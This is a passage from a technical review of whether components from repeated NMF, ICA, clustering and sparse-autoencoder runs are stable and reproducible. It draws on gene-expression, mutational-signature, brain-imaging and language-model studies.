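cNMF next holds the usages fixed and fits the programs again, this time to all the genes and in standard units of gene activity. This extends each program beyond the 2,000 genes used at the start. According to PyPI, version 1.4 of the software added one more refit of the usages, based on these full programs, which made the results more accurate in simulations.

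*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) applies much the same method to brain scans and artificial neural networks, but averages the weights of the best-matching component from each run instead of refitting. The advantage of refitting is that it finds the best usages for the dictionary actually reported. The same issue arises with a consensus dictionary for sparse autoencoders, since each encoder learned to produce codes for its own run's dictionary rather than for the consensus dictionary.

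The refit can also apply existing programs to new cells. Kotliar, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible single-cell annotation of programs underlying T cell subsets*, turned this step into a separate tool called starCAT. In one simulation, they learned programs from reference datasets of 100,000 cells and estimated their usages in a new set of 20,000. For programs present in both, starCAT was more accurate than running cNMF from scratch on the new cells, probably because the larger references gave better programs.

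### A simulation with known programs

To test whether cNMF recovers the right programs, Kotliar and colleagues simulated 15,000 cells of 13 equally common types, each with its own identity program. In four of the types, 30% of the cells also used a shared activity program, which supplied 10% to 70% of their gene activity. About 6% of the simulated cells were doublets, which are two cells recorded as one. The researchers generated 20 datasets at each of three noise levels.

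They ran NMF, ICA and latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method best known for finding topics in documents, 200 times each. The components matched to the same true program varied considerably between runs, especially for NMF and LDA. These two methods also gained the most from the consensus procedure, as expected if it works by removing variation between runs. Of all the factorization methods tested, cNMF most often recovered the activity program, with recovery defined as a correlation above 0.80 with the true program.

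A harder test was to identify which genes belonged to the activity program. Kotliar and colleagues counted a gene as part of the program if the program at least doubled its activity. They scored each gene by how strongly its activity rose with the program's usage, set the cutoff so that 5% of the selected genes were wrong (a false discovery rate of 5%), and measured the share of the program's genes that were found.

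| Method | Share of activity genes found |
|---|---|
| cNMF | 61% |
| Consensus ICA | 57% |
| Clustering with the true labels | 56% |

The clustering in the last row used information that a real analysis would not have. It grouped together the cells that drew at least 40% of their activity from the activity program, and grouped the rest by their true type. It was meant as an upper limit for methods that put each cell in one group, but cNMF exceeded it without using the labels. Clustering also wrongly assigned activity genes to the identity programs of the cell types that used them.

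cNMF leads consensus ICA by only four percentage points, and the comparison somewhat favours NMF because the simulation built each cell's expected gene activity as a weighted sum of non-negative programs, the form NMF assumes. In real cells, one program can suppress genes that another switches on, and Kotliar and colleagues acknowledge that cNMF cannot represent this. They also chose NMF for its speed and because its usages can be read as proportions.

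The usages were fairly accurate. With a usage cutoff of 10%, cNMF correctly classified 91% of the cells that used the activity program and 94% of those that did not. It represented doublets as mixtures of two identity programs, and recovered the programs even when half of the simulated cells were doublets.

Chapple, Liu and colleagues (2024) later got slightly less favourable results on a simulation of the same design, in *An integrated single-cell RNA-seq map of human neuroblastoma tumors and preclinical models*. With K set to the true number of programs, 14, cNMF recovered only 13, and it needed a larger K to find them all.

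### Rare cell types

Equal numbers of every cell type make the task easier than it is in real tissue. When reviewers questioned this assumption, Kotliar and colleagues responded by simulating 15 cell types in proportions taken from mouse brain data. The most common type made up 21.5% of the cells and the rarest 0.6%, or about 90 cells in 15,000. Four types were below 1%.

With programs as distinct as in the main simulation, cNMF found 13 of the 15 identity programs, while consensus ICA and a standard clustering method each found 12. When Kotliar and colleagues doubled the setting that controls how strongly the programs differ, both consensus methods found all 15. They concluded that a rare cell type is harder to detect unless its program stands out, and that assuming equal proportions had not changed the ranking of the methods.

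The result also shows a limit of combining runs. A program used by 90 cells contributes little to the total error, so a run may reduce the error more by using a component for variation within a common cell type. If few runs find the rare program, the outlier filter will remove it, and if none do, there is nothing to combine. More runs would not help in either case, because ρ sets the share of runs in which a program must appear. A program's absence from the consensus is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist, particularly if it would be rare and faint.

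### A test on real neurons

The true gene programs in real tissue are unknown, but an experiment can provide a partial substitute. Kotliar and colleagues reanalysed 15,011 neurons from the visual cortex of mice that other researchers had raised in darkness and then exposed to light for zero, one or four hours. They gave cNMF the cells from all three groups without the exposure times.

cNMF found 20 programs, of which they interpreted 14 as identity and six as activity programs. Three of the activity programs tracked the light exposure. One rose after an hour and the other two mainly after four hours, one of them more in the upper layers of the cortex and the other more in the deeper layers. The genes in these programs overlapped strongly with those that the original researchers had found by comparing the exposure groups directly.

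The other three activity programs did not vary with light exposure. Kotliar and colleagues suggest that they reflect the release of signalling proteins, the formation of synapses and possibly a response to stress, but call these interpretations speculative. All six programs had passed the same outlier filter, so recurrence across runs could not be used to tell which of them had a known cause, and the exposure times were needed to identify those.

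## How many components should be kept, and do the stable ones reappear in new data?

Icasso and consensus NMF both leave the number of components to the user. This choice affects every component in ICA and NMF, as Sompairac, Nazarov and colleagues (2019) note in *Independent Component Analysis for Unraveling the Complexity of Cancer Omics Datasets*. It matters little in PCA, because adding a tenth component leaves the first nine unchanged.

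### Merged patterns and single-gene components

Keeping too few components forces separate patterns into the same component. ICA usually uses PCA to reduce the data to M dimensions, then rotates M axes in that space. If four independent processes shape the data and M is 3, no rotation can give each process its own axis, so at least one component will be a mixture.

With too many components, one pattern may split into several narrower ones, as happens in sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries. The extra components may also fit quirks of the sample. In gene-activity data, many of them consist almost entirely of one gene.

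Single-gene components appear because ICA looks for patterns that are far from Gaussian. A component here is a list of weights, one per gene. Kurtosis is one measure of how far the list is from Gaussian. If the weights average about zero, it is the average of their fourth powers divided by their variance squared. A Gaussian list has a kurtosis of 3. For a list of 20,000 genes, the kurtosis is about 200 if 100 genes share the same weight and the rest have zero weight, and about 20,000 if only one gene has a non-zero weight. Once M is large enough for some direction to isolate one erratic gene, an algorithm that maximizes kurtosis will tend to find that direction.

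### Where stability breaks down

In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (2017), Kairov, Cantini and colleagues used the stability scores to choose M. They analysed gene-activity measurements from 13,027 tumour samples in 37 datasets. Thirty-two of the datasets covered one cancer type each, and the other five were additional breast cancer datasets.

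For each dataset, they tried every M from 2 to 50 and then every fifth value up to 100, or up to 90% of the number of samples in small datasets. At each M, they applied Icasso to 100 runs from new random starts, which gave an Iq score for each of the M clusters. The project took about 1,500 hours of processor time.

Sorting the M scores from highest to lowest gives a "stability profile". In METABRIC, the largest of the breast cancer datasets, the average score fell as M increased, but the average of the ten highest scores hardly changed. The scores were spread fairly evenly from high to low at small M, while many components scored between 0.2 and 0.4 at large M.

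To find where the change occurs, Kairov and colleagues plot the profiles for all values of M on one chart, as stability against rank. They then fit two straight lines to the points with a version of k-means that uses lines instead of centres. One line follows the steep, even profiles and the other the flat tail of unstable components. The rank at which the lines cross is the Maximally Stable Transcriptome Dimension (MSTD). For example, if the steep line is 1 − 0.025 × rank and the flat one is 0.4 − 0.002 × rank, they cross at a rank of about 26.

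The MSTD is roughly the largest size at which unstable components do not yet dominate. Despite its name, it is not the size with the highest average stability, which would usually be very small. The method needs no threshold, but it assumes that the profiles bend clearly enough for two lines to describe them.

The MSTD was 29 for METABRIC and generally between 15 and 30 for relatively large datasets. It rose with the number of samples, though less than two standard PCA-based estimates did. At the MSTD, the components together captured between 45% and 75% of the variance in gene activity, with a median of 56%.

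### What changes when M is too large

Extracting many more components than the MSTD had surprisingly little effect on the components found at the MSTD. Kairov and colleagues compared the components at the MSTD with those at M = 100. They counted two components as a reciprocal match if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart, and 90% of the MSTD components had such a match. For the most stable components, the correlation was usually above 0.8.

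About 15% of the MSTD components had both a reciprocal match and a second, one-way match, which indicates a split. If one component splits into three, it may be the best match for all three, but only one of them can be its best match in return.

At least one split had a clear biological meaning. In METABRIC, a single component reflected the general presence of immune cells in a tumour from M = 4 onwards. From M = 30, several components matched it, and their most heavily weighted genes pointed to T cells, B cells and myeloid cells. The better choice depends on whether the analyst wants to study immune cells in general or each type separately.

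Other known patterns appeared at different values of M. A cell-division component was hard to detect below the MSTD, but once it appeared it remained distinct up to M = 100, where it ranked seventh in stability. A component for myofibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, was present at every M above 7 but became less stable above 45. The inflammation component, already known from earlier studies, could be found reliably only when M was above 38, so an analyst who stopped at METABRIC's MSTD of 29 would have missed it.

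### A test on six breast cancer datasets

These stability scores measured only algorithmic reliability. Kairov and colleagues tested whether the scores also predicted which components would reappear in other patients by separately decomposing six breast cancer datasets, with M = 100. The datasets came from different groups of patients and several measurement technologies.

They linked components from different datasets if they were reciprocal matches with a correlation above 0.3. Each component's reproducibility score was the sum of its correlations with its matches in the other five datasets. A component with three matches, at correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, would score 1.9 out of a possible 5.

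Components that ranked within the MSTD by stability were more likely to reappear than those ranked below it. Ranking by kurtosis or explained variance, the two usual ways of ordering ICA components, did not predict reappearance. Kurtosis ranks single-gene components highest, which would explain its failure. Explained variance may fail because a technical fault in one laboratory can account for much of the variation in that laboratory's data and be absent everywhere else.

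A correlation of 0.3 is a lenient threshold, since one set of weights then accounts for only 9% of the variance in the other. But weak matches add little to the score, so they are unlikely to explain why stability did better than the other two rankings.

Some low-ranked components reappeared too, including several dominated by one gene or a small group, such as TFF1 and TFF3. In METABRIC, 98 genes drove at least one of these narrow components. Far more of these genes than expected by chance belonged to a set that is more active in breast tumours with oestrogen receptors. Kairov and colleagues concluded that at least some narrow components are biologically meaningful. A low stability score is therefore a reason to check a component against other data before discarding it.

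Kairov and colleagues also found more matches above 0.3 between datasets when they used Icasso to combine repeated runs than when they did not. *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes* compared several methods on 14 colorectal, eight breast and four ovarian cancer datasets. Sompairac and colleagues report that ICA with repeated runs gave more reproducible components than the other methods, including PCA and NMF.

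### Why a stable component may not reappear

Components that recur across runs may still not reappear in new data. Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, applied ICA to five sets of gene-activity data from the bacterium *E. coli*. They ran FastICA 100 times, kept the components that recurred in about half the runs, repeated this procedure ten times and kept only the components that appeared every time. Of the 336 remaining components, only 151 (45%) had a reciprocal match above 0.3 in another dataset.

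The other 185 components were not necessarily false just because they had no match. Some reflected genes that one laboratory had deleted or made more active, and only one component of this kind had a match elsewhere. These components correctly described a feature of their own dataset that the other bacteria did not share. ICA also cannot find a component for a regulator (a molecule that switches a group of genes on or off) if the regulator's activity never changes in the data. The datasets covered different nutrients, mutations and antibiotics, so some regulators were probably active in only one of them.

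Other components were probably noise. Sastry and colleagues could not interpret 30% to 50% of the components in the three datasets measured with microarrays, an older technology. Across all five datasets, the components they could not interpret varied more between repeat measurements of the same condition than the rest did.

Matching components one to one can also miss a real correspondence. All five datasets produced a component for CysB, a regulator of sulphur use, and these components shared 87% of their genes on average. The component from the smallest dataset, with 56 samples, also included genes for making several amino acids, which appeared in separate components in the larger datasets. A weighted sum of ten components from the largest dataset partly reproduced this combined component (R² = 0.47). The smallest dataset had too little variation to separate the patterns.

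When Sastry and colleagues pooled the five datasets, they obtained 181 components, 75% of which matched at least one component from a dataset analyzed separately. Of the 44 new components, 21 corresponded to regulators that they could not distinguish using any single dataset, and 12 were dominated by one gene. Nearly all the components that disappeared were either uninterpretable or resulted from genetic changes in particular strains.

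Kotliar and colleagues found similar evidence for consensus NMF when they applied it to a second set of neurons from the mouse visual cortex, taken from animals that had not been kept in darkness. One of the light-response programs from their main dataset had a close counterpart there, with a correlation of 0.65. The program they had tentatively linked to the release of signalling proteins also had a counterpart, but with a correlation of only 0.36. This second match makes the program less likely to be an accident of one experiment, but it does not confirm what the program does.

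### OptICA: following components across sizes

McConn, Lamoureux and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal dimensionality selection for independent component analysis of transcriptomic data*, tested ways of choosing M on bacterial data. Many of the regulators in these bacteria are known, along with the genes they control, so the team could check the components against them. They used two *E. coli* datasets, with 278 and 815 samples, one *Staphylococcus aureus* dataset with 108, and one *Bacillus subtilis* dataset with 269.

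At each size, they ran FastICA 100 times and clustered the results with DBSCAN. Like RobustICA's default method, DBSCAN starts a cluster only where enough estimates lie close together. They required about 50 estimates within a distance of 0.1 on Icasso's scale of 1 − |r|, so a component had to recur in about half the runs with a correlation of at least 0.9. Unlike Icasso, this procedure can extract 200 components per run and keep far fewer.

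McConn and colleagues then linked components at neighbouring sizes if their correlation was above 0.3, producing a tree. At small sizes, one *E. coli* component contained the genes controlled by two regulators, XylR and CsqR. At larger sizes, it split into one component for each regulator. Once a component appeared, it nearly always persisted at larger sizes. Eventually most new branches were single-gene components, which McConn and colleagues defined as those whose highest weight was more than twice the next highest. In the larger *E. coli* dataset, almost every new component above M = 500 was a single-gene component.

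At each size, their selection method, OptICA, counts the "conserved" components (those that closely match a component at the largest size tried) and the components that are not dominated by a single gene. It selects the size at which the two counts are equal.

Suppose that 100 components survive the clustering at some size. Ten are single-gene components that persist to the largest size, and the other 90 are multi-gene components. If 80 of those 90 also persist, then 90 components persist in total, which equals the number of multi-gene components. The chosen size is the one where these two counts are equal, so it has as many multi-gene components that do not persist as single-gene components that do. Unresolved mixtures are the larger problem below this size, and single-gene components are the larger problem above it.

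### How the rules compared

McConn and colleagues compared OptICA with the MSTD and with a common rule that sets M to the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The MSTD was too small for the 278-sample *E. coli* dataset and for *S. aureus*, because the number of components matching known regulators was still rising at that point. For the other two datasets, the MSTD calculation did not converge on a stable answer.

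The variance rule gave different errors on different datasets. On the larger *E. coli* dataset, it produced 179 components, of which 51 were dominated by one gene. OptICA greatly reduced the number of these single-gene components, with little loss of known regulators. On *B. subtilis*, the variance rule gave too few components and found only about half of the recoverable regulators. OptICA recovered many more, and it separated the genes regulated by NadR from those regulated by BirA, which the variance rule had merged.

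The number of single-gene components is a weak test of OptICA, because the method is designed to limit them. Comparing the components with known regulators is a more independent test. For each component that matched a regulator, McConn and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the component's genes that the regulator controls) and recall (the share of the regulator's genes that the component includes). If a component has ten genes, and eight of them are among a regulator's 16 known targets, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

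OptICA clearly improved the average F1 score on *B. subtilis*, but overall its scores did not differ significantly from the variance rule's. Its main advantage was that it avoided the variance rule's large errors on two of the four datasets.

These results do not show that the MSTD is a poor choice for tumours. A tumour sample mixes many cell types, and human gene regulation is harder to separate into independent parts, so the stability of ICA components may decline differently than in bacteria. OptICA also treats single-gene components as a sign that too many components were extracted, whereas Kairov and colleagues found some that reappeared in other patients.

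Kim, Catoiu and colleagues (2026) write in *The iModulon framework* that OptICA remains the standard choice for bacterial data. They caution that keeping only recurrent components may miss some real patterns and include some false ones.

### Why the most stable size can be the wrong one

For consensus NMF, Kotliar and colleagues plot stability and reconstruction error against the number of components, K. Error alone cannot determine K, because adding a component to the best solution never makes the fit worse. They therefore look for a K with reasonably low error and reasonably high stability.

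They measure stability by the silhouette score, which compares a, a program's average distance to its own cluster, with b, its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A program's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the score is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The score for a given K is the average over the programs from all the runs.

Kotliar and colleagues advise against simply choosing the K with the highest stability. They write that this can often miss real biological signals, and in their simulation it would have selected the wrong K.

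Stability can be high at the wrong K because different runs can produce the same mixture of programs. Suppose that two programs are often active in the same cells and K is one too small. Merging those two may worsen the fit less than any other way of saving a component, in which case nearly every run will merge them. The merged programs from different runs will then form a tight cluster with a high silhouette score. At the correct K, the runs may place the boundary between the two programs differently, so the score can be lower than it was at the wrong K.

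As a second guide, Kotliar and colleagues plotted the variance explained by each principal component and looked for the point where the curve levels off. They argue that NMF will probably need at least that many components, because K principal components always fit the data at least as well as K non-negative ones. They also considered whether the programs at several values of K made biological sense, so their final choice was partly subjective.

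The exact value of K made little difference to their conclusions. When they varied K by up to four in either direction, each step down lost about one program and each step up added about one. All the original programs were still present at the larger values, with correlations above 0.7. This agrees with the ICA results, in which components mostly remained when more were extracted.

### One size or several?

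There may be no single correct number of components. Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, fitted five methods at 28 sizes, from 2 to 200 components: PCA, ICA, NMF and two kinds of autoencoder that compress the data into a small number of hidden units. Strong patterns, such as tumour type, were clearest at small sizes, while subtler ones, such as the activity of particular pathways, needed more components.

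In a dataset of healthy tissue, the component that best distinguished men from women came from NMF with 200 components. Only three genes had much weight in it, all on the Y chromosome. The component that best identified amplification of the MYCN gene, a sign of poor prognosis in the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, came from an autoencoder with 50 hidden units. It also distinguished cell lines with the amplification from those without it in a separate dataset not used in training.

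Way and colleagues recommend combining components from many sizes and methods, because the combined set matched the most known groups of genes. Some increase in coverage is expected because a larger set has more chances to match any given group. The approach also produced 30,850 components per dataset, and analysts would have to interpret them even though many are variants of one another.

The best number also depends on the amount of data. Kim and colleagues list three analyses of *S. aureus* that found 29 components in 108 samples, 76 in 385 and 163 in 3,467. The larger collections covered more conditions, so ICA could separate patterns that had varied together in the smaller ones and detect patterns that had not varied at all.

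Stability is therefore more useful for ranking a given number of components than for choosing that number. Ranking cannot separate two patterns that every run has merged, but it can move unstable extra components to the bottom of the list. This is a reason to extract slightly too many components rather than too few, although the computation required limits the number. Kairov and colleagues stopped at 100 components partly because FastICA converges much less reliably at higher numbers.

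## Can a component recur in every run and still be wrong?

Yes, because rerunning a decomposition reveals only the errors that differ from run to run. If the method, its settings or the data push every run towards the same mistake, the runs will agree on it, just as a scale that reads two kilograms too high is off by the same amount every time. Bootstrapping doesn't solve this, because every resample comes from the same data and goes through the same method.

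Statisticians have developed this objection most fully for clustering, where analysts often choose the number of clusters that gives the most stable result. Their results are also relevant to decompositions, because k-means is a very restricted decomposition in which the cluster centres form the dictionary and each observation's code is 1 for the nearest centre and 0 for the rest.

### A wrong answer that every run finds

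Suppose a third of the data points lie at 0 on a line, a third at 2 and a third at 10. There are three groups, but we run k-means with two clusters. K-means is designed to minimize the average squared distance between each point and its centre. Merging the groups at 0 and 2 puts a centre at 1 and gives an average of (1 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.67. Merging the groups at 2 and 10 puts a centre at 6 and gives (0 + 16 + 16)/3 ≈ 10.67.

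The algorithm finds the better solution when it starts from any two of these positions. If one centre starts at 10 and the other at 0 or 2, the groups at 0 and 2 share a centre immediately. If the centres start at 0 and 2, the points at 10 join the centre at 2, which moves to 6. The points at 2 are now closer to 0 than to 6, so they switch, and the centres again end up at 1 and 10. A new sample would change the proportions slightly but leave the grouping the same. Every run therefore produces a cluster centred near 1, where there are no data.

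Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006) proved a general version of this in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They measure instability as how often clusterings of two independent samples disagree about whether two random points belong together. If the objective has a single best solution and the algorithm approaches it as the samples grow, instability falls to zero, because both clusterings end up close to that solution and therefore close to each other. The proof doesn't require the number of clusters to be right.

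Instability appears when several solutions are equally good, usually because the data are symmetric. In one of their examples, the data spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. To find three clusters, k-means must split one interval, and both choices are equally good, so different samples give different answers. The tie disappears if the right-hand interval holds slightly more than half of the data. At 51%, the average squared distance to the cluster centers is about 0.82 if k-means splits that interval and 0.84 if it splits the other. Given enough data, it will always split the right-hand one, and three clusters will look perfectly stable.

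Real data are rarely symmetric, so Ben-David and colleagues concluded that stability is a poor way to choose the number of clusters. The same reasoning should apply to any decomposition with one best solution that every run reaches. This is how NMF can merge the same two gene programs in every run.

### Reruns expose splits better than merges

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, calls the theorem's implications "distressing" but argues that they depend partly on the unrealistic assumption that the algorithm always finds the best solution. In practice, k-means often stops at a local minimum, and the number of local minima it commonly reaches can depend on whether the number of clusters is right.

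Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, proved this for a simple case with two well-separated, bell-shaped groups on a line. Their procedure puts at least one starting centre in each group. With two centres, k-means then finds the two groups almost every time. With three, one group starts with two centres, and centres tend to stay in the group where they started. About half of the runs therefore split the left group and half split the right. This disagreement shows there is one cluster too many.

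That guarantee does not hold when the number of clusters is too small. Von Luxburg describes a dataset with three groups of equal size, where the actual k-means algorithm, set to find two clusters, nearly always merges the same pair. When one group holds 60% of the data, the algorithm sometimes merges one pair and sometimes another. Whether a merge is stable can therefore depend on small details of the data.

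It is also hard to conclude much from a stable result alone. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that high instability implies that many data points lie close to the boundaries between clusters, which suggests that the boundaries cut through real groups. They also constructed counterexamples showing that low instability does not imply that few points lie near the boundaries. Von Luxburg considers these counterexamples artificial and expects the implication to hold for most real data.

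Von Luxburg cautions that the conclusions of this theory apply to around ten clusters rather than 100, so they offer little reassurance about a sparse autoencoder with thousands of features.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Repeated runs will agree to some extent even on data without any groups, so some agreement is not evidence of real groups. Analysts can correct for this by shuffling each variable's values separately, which destroys any groups, and comparing the stability scores of the real and shuffled data. A sparse autoencoder trained on a network with random weights provides a similar baseline.

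Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013), in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, derived a formal test of whether ICA components are consistent across people or sessions. They run ICA separately on each person's brain scans and calculate how similar two people's components must be before chance becomes an implausible explanation. Under their null hypothesis, the components are unrelated either because the algorithm failed and returned a random rotation of the true components, or because the people's brain patterns have nothing in common.

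Chance similarity depends on how much independent detail the brain maps contain. Neighbouring points in a scan are nearly alike, so a map with 10,000 points has far fewer than 10,000 independent values. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar estimate the effective number from the similarities themselves:

ñ = 1 / (average squared similarity between components of different people)

Under the null hypothesis, the squared similarity of two components approximately follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (ñ − 1)/2. This is the distribution for two random directions in a space of ñ dimensions, where a typical similarity is about 1/√ñ.

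The test must also allow for the number of comparisons. Ten people with 48 components each give 103,680 pairs of components from different people. To keep the chance of any false cluster at 5%, the test starts a cluster only from a pair so similar that chance would produce it about once in two million comparisons. If ñ is 400, a typical chance correlation is 0.05 and the required correlation is about 0.25. The method then adds components from other people under a looser rule, which limits the share of wrongly added components rather than the chance of any error.

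In simulations with a target error rate of 10%, the chance of at least one false cluster stayed near or below 10% in most cases but rose to 15% when the noise was strongly non-Gaussian. The share of wrongly added components was always well below 10%.

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar then analysed ten-minute resting scans from ten people. With 48 components per person and the stricter of two clustering rules, only 31% of the components joined a cluster. They formed 36 clusters, each with components from about four people on average, and some clusters matched well-known brain networks, including those for movement and hearing. With 75 components per person, the share that joined a cluster rose to 49%, so a component's failure to join one may reflect the settings more than the component itself.

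The test only excludes chance. A correlation of 0.25 is far too low to show that two components are the same. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar note that artifacts sometimes form consistent clusters too, and the test cannot distinguish brain activity from a fault that affects everyone's scans. Comparing people removes the quirks of any one person's data, but everyone's data still go through the same processing and the same ICA algorithm.

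### Mutations with known causes

Evidence from outside the decomposition can catch errors that all the runs share. Cancer research has such evidence, because tobacco smoke, failures of DNA repair and other causes of mutation leave characteristic patterns in a tumour's DNA. Alexandrov and colleagues developed the procedure behind cNMF to separate these patterns.

The data are counts of mutations in each tumour. The standard scheme sorts mutations into 96 classes by which DNA letter changed, what it changed to, and the letters on either side. NMF factors the resulting table of tumours by classes into "mutational signatures" (the components) and their activities in each tumour (the codes).

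*Uncovering novel mutational signatures by de novo extraction with SigProfilerExtractor* (Islam, Díaz-Gay and colleagues, 2022) describes software that automates the procedure. By default, the software tries every number of signatures from 1 to 25 and runs NMF 100 times for each. Before each run, it replaces every count with a random draw from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the original count, so a count of 100 typically becomes a number between 90 and 110. The runs therefore differ in their data, as they would with bootstrapping.

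The software matches signatures across the runs, clusters them and reports the average of each stable cluster. Like cNMF, it measures stability with silhouette scores. It chooses the number of signatures based on both stability and how well the signatures reconstruct the original counts.

To check whether the recurring signatures were correct, Islam and colleagues generated more than 60,000 artificial cancer genomes from known signatures. They compared SigProfilerExtractor with 13 other tools, counting a signature as correct if its cosine similarity to a true one was above 0.90. On noise-free data with up to five signatures, most tools had F1 scores above 0.90. With 25 or more signatures, a level of complexity they associate with about 60% of cancer types, SigProfilerExtractor scored about 0.90 and every other tool scored below 0.80.

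SigProfilerExtractor did almost equally well when Islam and colleagues gave it the true number of signatures. With that number fixed, every wrong signature leaves one true signature unmatched, so an F1 score of 0.90 means about one signature in ten was wrong. Each signature summarized 100 runs on data without added noise, so repeating the runs had not removed the errors.

With 5% noise, the software found 20% to 50% more true signatures than the other tools and about a fifth as many false ones. The tools also differ in how they fit the data and choose the number of signatures, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from combining runs.

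Islam and colleagues next analysed 4,643 whole cancer genomes and 19,184 exomes, which cover only the protein-coding parts of the genome. They found four new signatures and confirmed two of them in other groups of patients. One signature, SBS92, was associated with smoking, and they tentatively attributed it to direct damage from tobacco smoke in the bladder. The NMF input did not include smoking status, so a bias in the factorization alone would be unlikely to produce that association.

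Another safeguard is to repeat the analysis with a different method. *Geographic and age variations in mutational processes in colorectal cancer* used 500 NMF runs to extract mutational signatures from two groups of colorectal tumours, with 802 and 153 cases. The researchers then checked the signatures with mSigHdp, a tool built on a different statistical model. An error specific to NMF is less likely to appear in both results, but an error in the mutation counts could affect both because the tools use the same counts.

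A stable set of signatures can also be incomplete. *Identification and validation of a previously missed mutational signature in colorectal cancer* draws on existing SigProfilerExtractor results and describes a signature that earlier work had missed.

### Other patients and other instruments

Most gene programs have no known cause to check against, so researchers look for the same component in other datasets, as Kairov and colleagues did. In *Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes*, Cantini, Kairov and colleagues (2019) used this test to compare ICA, NMF and PCA.

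They again linked components that matched reciprocally between datasets. In the 14 colorectal cancer datasets, ICA with repeated runs left 65 components without a match in any other dataset, compared with 129 for NMF and 173 for PCA. It also produced 2,900 matches, about 1,000 more than the alternatives. A method that analyses all the datasets together and maximizes the correlations between them produced 3,730.

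Cantini and colleagues combined repeated runs only for ICA. For NMF, they also tried choosing the number of components by the cophenetic correlation, and their conclusions did not change. But they did not build consensus NMF components, as cNMF does, so their results support combining ICA runs but do not show that ICA is better than consensus NMF.

The comparison also showed that a shared bias can look like agreement. Before running ICA or PCA, Cantini and colleagues subtracted each gene's average activity. They couldn't do this for NMF, which doesn't allow negative values, and its components were strongly biased towards the average. Genes that are highly active in one set of tumours tend to be highly active in others, so two NMF components could match because of the average alone. The researchers therefore removed the average's contribution from every NMF component before matching them.

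Even after such precautions, some components that recurred across datasets had technical causes. One group reflected GC content, the share of the letters G and C in a gene's DNA, which can affect how well a laboratory method measures the gene. Finding a component in new patients doesn't rule out an error that many laboratories share.

The four ovarian cancer datasets were a more direct test for measurement error, because they covered the same 418 tumours measured with different technologies and so had no biological differences. ICA with repeated runs again did best, but its matched components had an average correlation of only 0.40. A component that appears in all four datasets is unlikely to be caused by a fault in one instrument, but it could still be specific to those patients.

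### When a sparse autoencoder has too few active features

The user of a sparse autoencoder sets, directly or indirectly, how many features are active for a typical input. This number is called L0, and a poor choice can push every run away from the correct answer. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if L0 is too low, the autoencoder can reduce its error by mixing separate features together.

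Suppose that patterns i and j are both present in an input, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but only the feature for i can be active. Tilting its decoder vector slightly towards j, by an amount ε, lets the feature reconstruct some of j, which reduces the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. On inputs where j is absent or has its own active feature, the tilt increases the error, but only in proportion to ε². For a small enough tilt, the reduction is larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum.

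Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with 50 known, perpendicular features, 11 of them active on average. An autoencoder with L0 set to 11 recovered the features exactly. With L0 set to 5, it learned mixtures of them, with a mean squared error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing the solution with the lowest error would select the wrong one.

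In a smaller experiment with five features, two of them active on average, training started from the correct dictionary with L0 set to 1.8 and still moved away from it. One feature tended to occur with the other four, and the dictionary entry for each of those four absorbed some of it. When the correlation was negative, they absorbed a negative amount, and when there was no correlation, the features did not mix. The proof above doesn't predict this dependence on correlation, probably because it covers a simplified autoencoder without the offsets b and b′.

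A new random seed doesn't remove the pressure to mix features, but different runs may still learn different mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated some of their experiments with five seeds on artificial data and three on language models. They report averages for whole dictionaries and did not match individual mixed features between runs, so their experiments don't show whether the same mixtures recur. In the five-feature experiment, the mixtures followed correlations in the data, which are the same for every run, so it is reasonable to expect those mixtures to recur.

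Mixing can be detected within a single dictionary because decoder vectors that absorb the same pattern become more similar to one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore calculate the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder vectors. On the artificial data, this average was lowest when L0 was correct.

They also trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and individual features were most useful for classifying text at around the same L0. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Average similarity is better for ruling out L0 values that are too low than for finding the best one, because on some layers it hardly changes over a wide range of L0.

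Changing the training data is a harder test than changing the seed, as it was for the cancer datasets. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on five partly overlapping text collections. They used two embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in an autoencoder trained on another collection. For principal components, the median share with a match was 1% and the highest was 15%.

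Peng and colleagues see this as evidence that the models build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features. The matches make it unlikely that the shared features are accidents of one collection of text, but each comparison used the same embedding model and autoencoder design. Under Peng and colleagues' theory, if two atomic features are always active together in the training data, an autoencoder has no basis for separating them, however many times it is run. It would need data in which one appears without the other.

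## What happens when a sparse autoencoder is trained many times?

Paulo and Belrose found that two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. They ran more detailed experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, using 32,768 features and 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Two runs on that model shared 42% of their features.

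### How Paulo and Belrose counted shared features

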